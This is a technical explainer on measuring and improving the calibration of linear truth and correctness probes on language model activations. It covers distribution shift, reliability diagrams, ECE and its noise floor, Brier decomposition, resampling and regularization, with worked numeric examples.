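# Calibration of truth and correctness probes on language model activations under distribution shift

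## Probes, their labels and what it means for a score to be calibrated

A probe is a small classifier that takes some of the numbers a language model computes internally while processing text and outputs a score between 0 and 1. The score stands for the probability that a statement is true in a truth probe, and the probability that the model's own answer is right in a correctness probe. Scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the statements with a score of 0.7 are true.

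Probes take little extra compute because they reuse activations the model computes anyway. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) note that probes already serve as first-stage monitors. They also name distribution shift as a known weakness. Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to fit the probe and the data it is later applied to. People who use the score to decide which answers need a slower, more resource-intensive check need a 0.7 to mean the same thing on both datasets.

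### From a sentence to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes this process as a running sum, called the residual stream, in which each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. The model predicts the next token from the vector at the end of the stack. An activation, or hidden state, is the vector at one layer and one token position. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers, each activation has 4,096 entries. A sentence of eight tokens therefore produces 256 activations, and whoever builds a probe has to choose which to use.

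Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, run statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." through the model and keep the activation at the final token, the full stop. In models of this type, each position receives information only from earlier positions, so only the last has access to the whole sentence. Experiments by Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, also support this choice. They gave a model a false statement placing Chicago in Canada, followed by a request to label it. They then replaced single activations with those from the same text about Toronto, which makes the statement true, and measured how far the model's answer moved towards TRUE. One influential group of activations was over the statement's last word and closing punctuation. The punctuation was the safer choice of the two, because activations over the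 last word sometimes clustered by the word itself, with sentences ending in "China" grouped together whether true or false.

How well a probe separates true from false statements also depends on the layer. Poulis and colleagues fit a separate probe at each layer. For simple statements about cities, the probes separate true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards, while for arithmetic the separation appears in much later layers.

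With the activation h in hand, a linear probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a list of 4,096 weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a single number called the intercept. The product w·h is the sum of the entries multiplied by their weights. Adding b gives the logit, or log-odds, which the sigmoid function σ converts into a score. In an invented example, if the Paris activation gives w·h = 2.3 and b = −0.3, the logit is 2.0 and the score is 0.88. A logit of zero gives a score of 0.5.

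The weights come from labelled examples. Poulis and colleagues use 1,594 statements about cities, half of them true, with 1,116 for training and the rest for testing. Training adjusts w to reduce a penalty, the cross-entropy, which is −ln p for a true statement and −ln(1 − p) for a false one. A score of 0.88 gives a penalty of 0.13 if the statement is true and 2.1 if it is false. Training does not change the language model. Over many examples, the penalty is smallest when the score equals the share of them that are true, which is the reason to treat the score as a probability. This holds for data like the training data, but the training procedure does not ensure it for other data.

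Poulis and colleagues omit b and subtract the average training activation from h, because they are interested in w as a "truth direction". This can harm calibration because it fixes the score at 0.5 for the average training activation. If a new dataset has a different average along w, every logit shifts by the same amount.

### Truth labels and correctness labels

The formula is the same whatever the 1s and 0s stand for. A truth probe's labels record whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" is true, which doesn't depend on the model processing it. A correctness probe's labels come from checking the model's own answers, so they can change when the model does. Marks and Tegmark separate truth from correctness by using only declarative statements. Under their definition, "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value, although it contains a correct answer.

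Correctness labels need care even within one experiment. Campos and colleagues had two models write programs and then asked each model whether its program was correct, Yes or No. One label records whether the program passes its tests, and the other records whether the model's verdict agrees with the tests. When a model rightly rejects its own faulty program, the program label is 0 and the verdict label is 1 for the same activation. Anyone who mistook a probe trained on one label for a probe trained on the other would misinterpret its score in such cases.

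The people who build a truth dataset choose its base rate, the share of items with label 1, and usually set it at half, whereas the base rate of a correctness dataset is the model's accuracy. Among the programs that Campos and colleagues collected, it ranged from 24.0% for Qwen3-Coder writing C++ to 80.4% for gpt-oss on LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithmic programming problems.

A model that samples its answers may also get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) therefore generated 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, they added 20 copies of the question to the training set with label 1 and 10 copies with label 0, so the ideal score was two thirds.

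### Calibration and discrimination

A probe is calibrated on a dataset if, for every score s it assigns, the share of positive labels among items with that score is s. Discrimination is how well the probe ranks positive items above negative ones, and it depends only on the order of the scores. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn positive item scores above a randomly drawn negative one, with ties counting half. AUROC is 0.5 at chance level and 1 for a perfect ranking.

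An invented example shows how far apart the two can drift. Fifty statements receive five different scores, ten statements to each score.

| Score | True, out of 10 | Score after adding 3 to the logit | Score after tripling the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.001 |
| 0.30 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

The original scores are perfectly calibrated. The 25 true and 25 false statements form 625 true-false pairs. The true statement scores higher in 512.5 of them, counting each tie as half, so the AUROC is 0.82. Both altered columns keep the five groups in the same order, so their AUROC is also 0.82.

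Both changes make the scores wrong as probabilities. Adding 3 to the logits raises the average score to 0.90, although only half the statements are true, and a cutoff at 0.5 then accepts all fifty. Tripling the logits leaves the average at 0.50 and the cutoff sorts the statements as before, but the scores become far too extreme. For example, a group in which 70% of the statements are true gets a score of 0.93. Subtracting 3 from the logits would correct the first column and dividing them by 3 would correct the second, but neither correction works on the other column.

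A probe can also be calibrated but useless for telling true statements from false ones. This would happen if it gave all fifty statements a score of 0.5 and half of them were true.

Kadavath and colleagues describe AUROC as "indifferent to calibration", so a high AUROC is no evidence that the scores can be read as probabilities. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that when a correctness probe for factual questions is applied to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, its ranking transfers but its probability scale does not. Even a probe that ranks well and is calibrated does not show that the model itself holds a degree of belief, because calibration is a relation between scores and labels. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) argues that even obeying the probability axioms would be too weak a test of whether a model holds degrees of belief.

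### Label, covariate and concept shift

Data can change in several ways between fitting a probe and using it, and the standard classification is based on what stays fixed. We write y for the label and h for the activation.

Under label shift, the base rate changes but the distribution of activations within each class does not. Campos and colleagues trained their correctness probes on 512 passing and 512 failing programs. Suppose such a probe is calibrated on this even mixture and then applied, without rebalancing, to Qwen3-Coder's C++ programs, 24% of which pass. An activation that scores 0.5 is equally typical of passing and failing programs, but failing programs are now about three times as common as passing ones, so only 24% of the programs with that score pass. The probe's ranking quality, as measured by AUROC, does not change because AUROC depends only on how scores are distributed within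 each class.

Covariate shift changes the distribution of h but not the probability of y given h. A change of writing style is a natural example. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) took 500 medical exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and had a language model rewrite them in the style of a patient, a clinical note and a casual internet post. They designed the rewriting to change the activations while keeping every label the same. A probe that gave the exact probability of y at every possible h would stay calibrated under this shift. A real probe is fitted only on activations from textbook prose, and its weights may work poorly on other activations. Mishra and colleagues found that AUROC fell by an average of 0.095 on the three unfamiliar styles. This drop cannot by itself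 establish that the shift was purely covariate, since a change in the relation between h and y would also lower AUROC.

In concept shift, that relation changes. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements such as the one about Paris and applied them to negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." At layers 4 to 10 the AUROC was close to 0, so true negations almost always scored below false ones, and a high score indicated falsehood. Applying an increasing function to the scores cannot fix this, because it preserves the reversed order.

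In a less extreme case, *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports that correctness probes fitted on one kind of task fail on another, especially for long answers, although new probes fitted to each dataset can still do well. The activations evidently still contain the information, but its relation to correctness appears to differ between datasets.

Real dataset changes tend to mix all three kinds of shift. Campos and colleagues moved a probe for gpt-oss programs from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench, whose tasks use software libraries. The pass rate fell from 80.4% to 45.8%, and the probe's AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.575. Label shift alone could have lowered the pass rate but not the AUROC.

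### Early work, 2022–2023

In July 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained language models of up to 52 billion parameters to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. They added a small output layer for the prediction, much like a probe, but retrained the whole model along with it instead of keeping the model fixed. When trained only on trivia questions, the largest model was well calibrated on new trivia. It ranked arithmetic questions better than trivia, with an AUROC of 0.928 against 0.864, but its Brier score (the mean squared difference between score and outcome) on arithmetic was 0.194. Adding arithmetic and two other tasks to the training lowered that to 0.042. On LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage, the trivia-trained model gave uniformly low scores. Its Brier score there was 0.431, while a constant score of 0.5 would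 give 0.25.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) trains a linear probe without labels and leaves the model fixed. Its method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-no question into two statements, one for each answer, and applies the probe to the activations of both. It first subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the "Yes" statements and the average "No" activation from the "No" statements, so that the probe cannot simply detect which word is present. Training penalizes the probe when the two scores do not add up to 1. A second penalty, the square of the smaller score, is there to rule out the trivial solution of scoring both statements 0.5. Average accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own adjusted answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The objective does not require answers scored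 0.7 to be right 70% of the time, and the second penalty pushes scores towards 0 and 1.

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (April 2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained a small nonlinear network on activations from 6,084 true and false statements in six topics, always testing it on a topic left out of training. Its average accuracy was 71% for one language model and 83% for another.

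Azaria and Mitchell's second test is an early example of a classifier that ranked statements fairly well but was poorly calibrated, with scores that were mostly too high. The test used 245 statements that a language model had written, of which 48.6% were true. The classifier called about 70% of them true. At its best layer the AUROC was 0.76, but accuracy at the usual cutoff of 0.5 was only 64%. With a cutoff of about 0.88, chosen on a held-out 30% of the statements, accuracy on the rest was 71%.

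Li and colleagues fitted probes to the outputs of individual attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, the probe on the best head reached 83.3% accuracy. Probe accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher than the accuracy of the model's generated answers. This gap encouraged the idea that activations contain information about truth that does not reach the output.

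By then other researchers had objected that such probes fail on statements containing "not" and may track something that merely correlates with truth. Marks and Tegmark responded with simple, unambiguous statements and a basic probe, whose weights are the average activation of true statements minus that of false ones. In the larger models, probes trained on comparisons of numbers classified Spanish–English translations with over 95% accuracy. Adding the probe's direction to the activations of a false statement also made the model more likely to call it true. These results are good evidence about the direction but little evidence about probabilities, because the length of the difference vector, which sets how extreme the scores are, was never fitted to any frequency. Kevin Liu and colleagues studied calibration that same year and, by Poulis and colleagues' account, found that probes were often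 better calibrated on uncertain outputs.

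## Measuring calibration with reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Calibration is defined over all items with a given score, but a probe rarely gives two items exactly the same score. Analysts therefore group items with similar scores and compare the average score in each group with the share of items that are true. Meteorologists did this long before machine learning researchers. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2023) cites a table from 1920 that lists how often it rained when the forecast chance fell within each interval, such as 10% to 20%. The measured error depends on how the items are grouped as well as on the probe.

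### From a table of scores to a reliability diagram

Suppose a truth probe scores 20 statements, 10 of which are true. We first divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins, here five of width 0.2, and sort the statements into them by score. We then compute the mean score and the share of true statements in each bin. To keep the arithmetic exact, we assume that all the statements in a bin have the same score.

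| Bin | Statements | Mean score | True | Share true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 4 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 4 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 2 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.8–1 | 8 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

A reliability diagram has one point per bin, with the mean score on the horizontal axis and the fraction of statements that are true on the vertical axis. The points of a calibrated probe lie on the diagonal. Here the first point lies above it and the last two lie below it, so the lowest scores are too low and the highest are too high. A good diagram also shows the number of statements in each bin, because a point based on two statements is much less reliable than one based on eight.

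The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of items in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |s_b − q_b|

Here n is the total number of items, n_b is the number in bin b, s_b is their mean score, and q_b is the share of them that are true. The example gives 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.14.

Some researchers square the gaps, average them and take the square root, which gives 0.16 for the same table. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) uses this version because it is more sensitive to very badly calibrated scores. The two versions often have similar names, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

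### Brier score and log loss

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between score p and label y, and it needs no bins. Each of the six true statements with a score of 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the sum of squared differences, while each of the two false statements with that score adds 0.9025. The sum over all 20 statements is 4.5, so the Brier score is 0.225.

Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, describes the Brier score as strictly proper. This means that forecasters who report anything other than their best estimate of a probability can expect a worse score. The Brier score also splits into three parts, which *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives in two steps. In a bin where every item has score s and a share q is true, the average squared error is

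q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s² = (s − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is the squared calibration gap. The second is the error that would remain if the score were exactly q. Averaged over the bins, this second term equals ȳ(1 − ȳ) minus the variance of q between bins, where ȳ is the base rate. The result is

Brier = Σ w_b(s_b − q_b)² − Σ w_b(q_b − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ), with w_b = n_b / n.

The three terms are called reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability is the calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution is larger when the bins differ more in their share of true items, and uncertainty depends only on the base rate. In the example they are 0.025, 0.050 and 0.250, so the Brier score is 0.025 − 0.050 + 0.250 = 0.225. Replacing each score with the share of true items in its bin would reduce the reliability term to zero and lower the Brier score to 0.20. When scores vary within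 a bin, as they usually do, the three terms no longer give the exact Brier score, and Siegert points to two further within-bin terms that account for the difference.

Log loss is the cross-entropy penalty from training, averaged over the test items. It rises much faster than the Brier score for confident mistakes. Scoring every statement 0.5 would give a log loss of 0.693 and a Brier score of 0.25. The example probe has a slightly worse log loss, 0.707, but a better Brier score, 0.225. The two false statements it scored at 0.95 account for 42% of its log loss. A false statement with a score of exactly 1 would make the log loss infinite. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), a study of language models that grade answers, therefore keeps scores at least 0.000001 away from 0 and 1, which limits the penalty for one item to 13.8.

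### How bins change the result

Merging the first three bins of the example into one and the last two into another reduces ECE from 0.14 to 0.12. Using a single bin reduces it to 0.08, the difference between the mean score of 0.58 and the base rate of 0.50. Scores of 0.10 were too low and scores of 0.30 too high, so these errors partly cancel when they share a bin.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that the calibration error measured with bins never exceeds the true error and can be far below it. For any fixed set of bins, they construct a case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49, on a scale from 0 to 1. Binning also underestimates the error on ordinary data. For an image classifier tested on 25,000 images, 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as high.

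Analysts also choose where to put the bin edges. Equal-width bins are the most common choice, but if most scores lie near 0 or 1, the middle bins contain only a few items and their shares are very noisy. Equal-count bins avoid this by putting the same number of items in each bin. Roelofs and colleagues found in simulations that equal-count bins estimate the true error more accurately. However, a middle bin may have to stretch from 0.2 to 0.8 to collect enough items, and errors can easily cancel within a bin that wide.

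A probe that gives every item the same score can be calibrated but useless, and no choice of bins will reveal the problem. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that a constant score equal to overall accuracy has a calibration error of exactly zero. Giving all 20 statements a score of 0.5 would therefore lower ECE from 0.14 to 0, but the Brier score would worsen from 0.225 to 0.25 because resolution would fall to zero.

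### The noise floor

Even a perfectly calibrated probe has an ECE above zero on a finite test set. Suppose a bin has m items whose scores are all close to p. If the probe is calibrated, the fraction of true items varies around p from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/m). ECE uses the absolute gap between this fraction and the average score in each bin, so a fraction that is too high in one bin does not offset one that is too low in another. If the variation is approximately normal, the average absolute gap is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation.

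With 100 items spread evenly over 10 bins, each bin holds m = 10 items. In a bin with scores near 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.158 and the expected gap is 0.126. For scores near 0.05 or 0.95, the expected gap is about 0.055. The expected gap averaged over all ten bins is 0.10.

Many researchers regard an ECE below 0.05 as good calibration. Mishra and colleagues, for example, used this cut-off with 10 bins and 100 test statements. On a test set like this with evenly spread scores, a perfectly calibrated probe has an average ECE of 0.10, with a standard deviation of about 0.02, so it would rarely fall below 0.05, and the cut-off cannot separate well-calibrated probes from poorly calibrated ones.

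For evenly spread scores, B bins and n items, the floor is roughly 0.31 × √(B/n). With 10 bins, the floor falls to 0.05 at about 400 items and to 0.01 at about 10,000. Using fewer bins also lowers the floor, but it lets more overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within each bin. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) calls the first problem statistical bias and the second binning bias. Statistical bias raises ECE and binning bias lowers it, so a reported ECE can be too high or too low.

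The floor also depends on the scores. If half of 100 items have a score of 0.02 and the rest 0.98, the floor is only about 0.015, because a calibrated probe would then make very few mistakes. To estimate the floor for a given probe, one can keep its scores, draw each label at random with the score as its probability of being 1, compute ECE, and average the result over a thousand repetitions. Roelofs and colleagues ran a similar simulation a million times for an image classifier with 200 items and 15 bins, and ECE was consistently large although the simulated classifier was perfectly calibrated. For the 20 scores in the example, the average ECE under perfect calibration is 0.14, the same as the measured value, so the table gives no evidence that the probe is miscalibrated, even though its diagram looks bad.

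### Debiased and smoothed versions

If the gaps are squared, the noise is easy to subtract. The expected squared gap in a bin is the true squared gap plus the variance of the share true. Kumar and colleagues studied an estimator from meteorology that estimates this variance from the bin itself:

Σ (n_b / n) · [(s_b − q_b)² − q_b(1 − q_b) / (n_b − 1)]

In the example, the uncorrected value is 0.025 and the corrected value is −0.061. An estimate of squared error can be negative even though the true value cannot, and this one again means that the gaps are no larger than noise would explain. Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of bins without the correction, but only in proportion to the square root of that number with the correction. The correction does not address errors that cancel inside a bin. *A Confidence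 Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) analyses a closely related estimator and finds that the remaining bias comes from nearly empty bins and the width of the bins.

Correcting absolute gaps is less simple. Kumar and colleagues propose redrawing the fraction of true labels in each bin from a normal distribution centered on its observed value, measuring how much this increases ECE, and subtracting the increase. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) replaces the random draws with an integral, which is faster.

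Roelofs and colleagues instead choose the number of bins from the data. Their sweep estimator starts with two equal-count bins and adds more as long as the share of true items never falls from one bin to the next. They used each estimator to choose the best recalibration method for ten image classifiers. The sweep estimator made the same choice as a reference estimate for seven classifiers, while ordinary ECE did so for three. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the sweep estimator for all its language model measurements.

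The sweep can be seriously misleading for probes under distribution shift because it assumes that statements with higher scores are more often true, and negated statements can reverse that order. The procedure then stops at a single bin, where ECE is the difference between the mean score and the base rate. On a balanced test set, that difference can be close to zero even for a probe that gets nearly every statement wrong.

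Because ECE uses bins, a tiny change in scores can also make it jump. If half of a set of statements are true and all score 0.5, ECE is zero. If the true statements instead score 0.499 and the false ones 0.501, a bin edge at 0.5 separates them, and ECE rises to about 0.5. SmoothECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran introduced, avoids such jumps by replacing bins with a weighted average of y − p that gives more weight to items with closer scores. The width of the weighting window is automatically set equal to the reported error. If SmoothECE is 0.05, shifting the scores by 0.05 on average is enough to make them perfectly calibrated.

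A related measure, smooth calibration error, bounds how much a gradual adjustment of the scores could lower the Brier score. *L₂-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (Fujisawa and Futami, 2025) restates a theorem that this possible reduction lies between the square of the smooth calibration error and twice its value, so an error of 0.1 means a possible reduction of between 0.01 and 0.2. The names are easy to confuse, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists two different measures called smooth ECE, one with a fixed window of 0.01 and the other with the automatic window.

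Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, estimate squared calibration error without bins or windows. They sort the items by score, multiply each item's y − p by that of the next item, and average the products. For a calibrated probe, these products average zero. Where scores are too high, neighbouring values of y − p both tend to be negative, so their product tends to be positive. The expected estimate never exceeds the true squared calibration error and approaches it as the test set grows.

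Even with better estimators, 100 items provide little information about calibration. Chatterjee and Barber give a test of perfect calibration that keeps its false alarm rate at the chosen level for any sample size. With 100 evenly spread scores and a 5% false alarm rate, it detects miscalibration only if their measure exceeds about 0.09, which corresponds to a typical gap of 0.3. The test is conservative by design, but no estimator of ECE is accurate for every possible relation between scores and labels, however large the sample. They all depend on the share of true items changing fairly smoothly with the score.

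### Resampling items that belong together

Confidence intervals for these measures usually come from the bootstrap. Analysts resample the test set with replacement to its original size, recompute the measure, and repeat this about a thousand times. They report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Resampling items individually treats them as independent, which is often wrong for probe data.

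Suppose a test set has 100 questions with 10 sampled answers each. If the model does not know a fact, many of its answers to that question will be wrong, and the probe may make the same mistake on all of them. If the errors on answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average error is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times what it would be for 1,000 independent answers. The test set then carries about as much information as 180 independent answers, and a confidence interval that ignores the correlation is less than half as wide as it should be. A bootstrap can account for the correlation by resampling whole questions and keeping all ten answers to each.

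The true and false versions of a fact should also be kept together. Mishra and colleagues sample facts instead of statements, so that both versions enter or leave the sample as a pair, and they keep both on the same side of the train-test split. Sampling single statements would also disturb the balance between true and false statements. With 100 pairs, the share of true statements would vary between samples with a standard deviation of about 0.035, although the dataset is designed to be exactly half true.

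Results from several models on several datasets are grouped by both model and dataset. Afrin and Shihab tested 448 transfers between domains, but these came from only eight models and eight domains. They therefore resampled models and domains, and warned that the number of transfers overstates the amount of information.

The bootstrap does not remove the noise floor in ECE, because each resampled test set adds sampling noise to the noise already in the original, so its ECE tends to be even higher. Bootstrap intervals for the Brier score or for the difference between the mean score and the base rate do not have this problem.

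### Badly calibrated groups behind a good overall figure

Errors can also cancel out when different kinds of input get the same score. For example, a probe might give a score of 0.8 to 100 statements about medicine, 95 of them true, and to 100 about law, 65 of them true. Together 80% are true, so their point on the reliability diagram lies on the diagonal. Finer bins would not reveal the problem, because the scores are identical.

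If the groups are known in advance, a separate diagram for each is enough. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for groups that nobody had defined. They trained a small network to position inputs so that those with similar errors lie close together, then averaged y − p over each input's neighbours. Scores are too high in regions where this average is clearly negative and too low where it is clearly positive. To keep the network from isolating every training item and reproducing its noise, they penalised neighbourhoods with too few items.

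In a synthetic test with three clusters, they made the scores too high in one, too low in another and correct in the third. The overall diagram looked nearly calibrated, but the method recovered the hidden errors with a correlation of 0.95. They then applied it to twelve language models on four datasets. In 18 of the 48 combinations, SmoothECE was at least 0.06 higher in the worse of the two regions than in the whole test set. That region contained 41% of the test items on average.

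This study used the language models' own probabilities as scores, so it does not establish how often probes have the same problem. But errors can cancel in this way for any single score. Recalibration methods that use only the score cannot correct such errors, because they give every score of 0.8 the same new value. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also tried averaging errors over neighbours in the models' raw hidden states. This mostly recovered the general overconfidence and missed the regions with opposite errors, so closeness between activations is a poor guide to finding them.

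The noise floor matters more when ECE is measured within groups, because each group has fewer items. If a test set of 1,000 items is split evenly among ten subjects, each subject has 100 items, and with ten bins even a calibrated probe would have an ECE of about 0.10 on each subject. For groups this small, the signed difference between the mean score and the fraction of items that are true is more informative. Its standard error is at most about 0.05 for a calibrated probe, and its sign shows whether the scores are too high or too low. Groups must also be defined without using the labels. Matta and colleagues illustrate the problem of subgroups with the answers a model got wrong, but every label in that subset is the same, so only a score of zero would be calibrated.

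### What a probe study should report

In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) call for every field of language research to report a calibration score beside its main measure. For probes this takes no new data, because AUROC already requires a score and a label for every item. Afrin and Shihab use the Brier score and log loss as their main measures and ECE as a secondary one, so that a constant score cannot look good just by matching the base rate. The same order makes sense for probes. Each score also needs a reference value, as shown here for the 20-statement example.

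| Measure | Example probe | Reference value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.58 | 0.50, the base rate |
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.50, a constant score |
| Brier score | 0.225 | 0.250, a constant score of 0.5 |
| Log loss | 0.707 | 0.693, a constant score of 0.5 |
| ECE, five equal-width bins | 0.14 | 0.14, a perfectly calibrated probe with the same scores |

A reliability diagram should accompany these figures and include the number of items in each bin or a histogram of the scores. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) recommends showing sharpness in the same plot, because two recalibration methods had calibration curves that were hard to tell apart but differed in sharpness. The study should also report the number of items and the number of independent facts or questions, compute confidence intervals by resampling those facts or questions, and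 give the mean score and the share of items that are true for each subject or type of input.

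## How regularization, sample size and probe type set the sharpness of scores

A linear probe can be overconfident even on new statements from the same source as its training data, usually because the training set has too few statements to determine thousands of weights. The length of the weight vector then depends largely on regularization, a penalty on large weights added to the training objective. A longer vector pushes the scores closer to 0 and 1.

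### Separable classes and saturated scores

A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 4,096 weights and an intercept, and Poulis and colleagues trained theirs on 1,116 statements about cities. With more weights than statements, some choice of weights and intercept will almost always give every true training statement a positive logit and every false one a negative logit, even if the labels are random.

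Perfect separation leaves the cross-entropy without a minimum. Suppose every true training statement has a logit of 2 and every false one a logit of −2, which gives a penalty of 0.127 per statement. Doubling w and b reduces the penalty to 0.018, and multiplying them by five reduces it to 0.00005. Scaling them up always lowers the penalty, so the training algorithm keeps increasing them until a stopping rule ends the run. Bai, Mei and colleagues point out in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) that the classifier then comes close to a step function, with scores near 0 or 1. Such a probe is overconfident unless the activation almost completely determines the label, as it seems to for simple statements about cities.

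Training data can be separable even when there are more statements than weights. In *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) studied simulated data with labels so noisy that even the true weights would misclassify 35% of items. The training data were still separable up to about 2.4 items per dimension, which would be about 9,800 statements for 4,096 dimensions. This is only a rough guide for probes, because the simulated inputs followed a normal distribution and activations may not. In the separable range, a score of 0.75 corresponded to a true frequency of only 50%. This is because huge weights give such moderate scores only to items almost exactly on the boundary, where both labels are equally likely.

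The standard remedy is a ridge (L2) penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the training objective. Very large weights then increase the penalty by more than they reduce the loss, so the objective again has a minimum at finite weights. *RAPTOR* (2026) calls this form of logistic regression a natural default for probes with few labelled examples. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, the parameter C controls the penalty, and a larger C means a weaker penalty.

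### Weight length as an inverse temperature

Multiplying w and b by a positive number k multiplies every logit by k, which is the same as dividing the logits by a temperature of 1/k. As in the earlier example with tripled logits, the ranking and the accuracy at a cutoff of 0.5 stay the same.

In an invented example, a probe scores new statements that fall into three equal groups, with logits of size 0.5, 1 and 2. Its confidence, meaning the probability it gives to the label it favours, is 0.62, 0.73 and 0.88 respectively, and we assume that its accuracy in each group equals its confidence. We also assume that the training statements have logits of the same sizes, but all with the right sign because the classes are separable.

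| w and b multiplied by | Temperature | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Log loss, training | Log loss, new statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.0001 | 3.71 |

The training loss falls all the way down the table, so we can't use it to choose the best multiplier. On new statements, the loss is lowest at a multiplier of 1. At a multiplier of 4, it is already above 0.69, the loss for a constant score of 0.5, although the probe is still right 74% of the time.

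For a probe with fixed weights, longer activations at the same angles would also make the scores sharper, because w·h is the length of w times the length of h times the cosine of the angle between them. In *Impact of Regularization on Calibration and Robustness*, Park, Kim and Lee (2024) studied image classifiers trained with softened labels, which replace the usual 0 and 1 with less extreme targets. This training shortened the vectors that enter the final layer, which improved calibration much as a higher temperature would.

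### Overconfidence without separation

More data can prevent separation without removing overconfidence. Bai and colleagues prove this for logistic regression without a penalty, assuming that inputs are normally distributed, that labels actually follow a logistic model, and that the number of items n and the number of dimensions d grow in a fixed ratio. When d/n is small, every score above 0.5 is too high and every score below 0.5 is too low, by an amount roughly proportional to d/n. Doubling the number of items roughly halves the error. Classical theory, which keeps d fixed while n grows, does not predict this bias because overconfidence and underconfidence are then about equally likely.

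Their formula traces the overconfidence to the length and direction of the fitted weights ŵ. If θ is the angle between ŵ and w*, the share of items with label 1 among those with score p is

E[σ( (‖w*‖ / ‖ŵ‖) · cos θ · σ⁻¹(p) + sin θ · ‖w*‖ · Z )].

Here ‖w*‖ is the length of w*, σ⁻¹(p) is the logit of p, and E averages over a standard normal variable Z. The part before the plus sign is the average true logit of these items. The part after it is the variation that the probe misses because ŵ points in a slightly wrong direction. The next table applies the formula to a score of 0.90 when the true weights have length 2.

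| Length of fitted weights | cos θ | Actual share with label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.90 |

Weights that are too long and weights that point the wrong way both cause overconfidence, and the two errors add up. The last row shows how a penalty can help by shortening the weights. If the direction is imperfect, the fitted weights have to be shorter than the true ones for the score to be calibrated. *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (2025) uses the same relation in a calibration method that adds random noise to the logits, with more noise when the fitted and true weights are less aligned.

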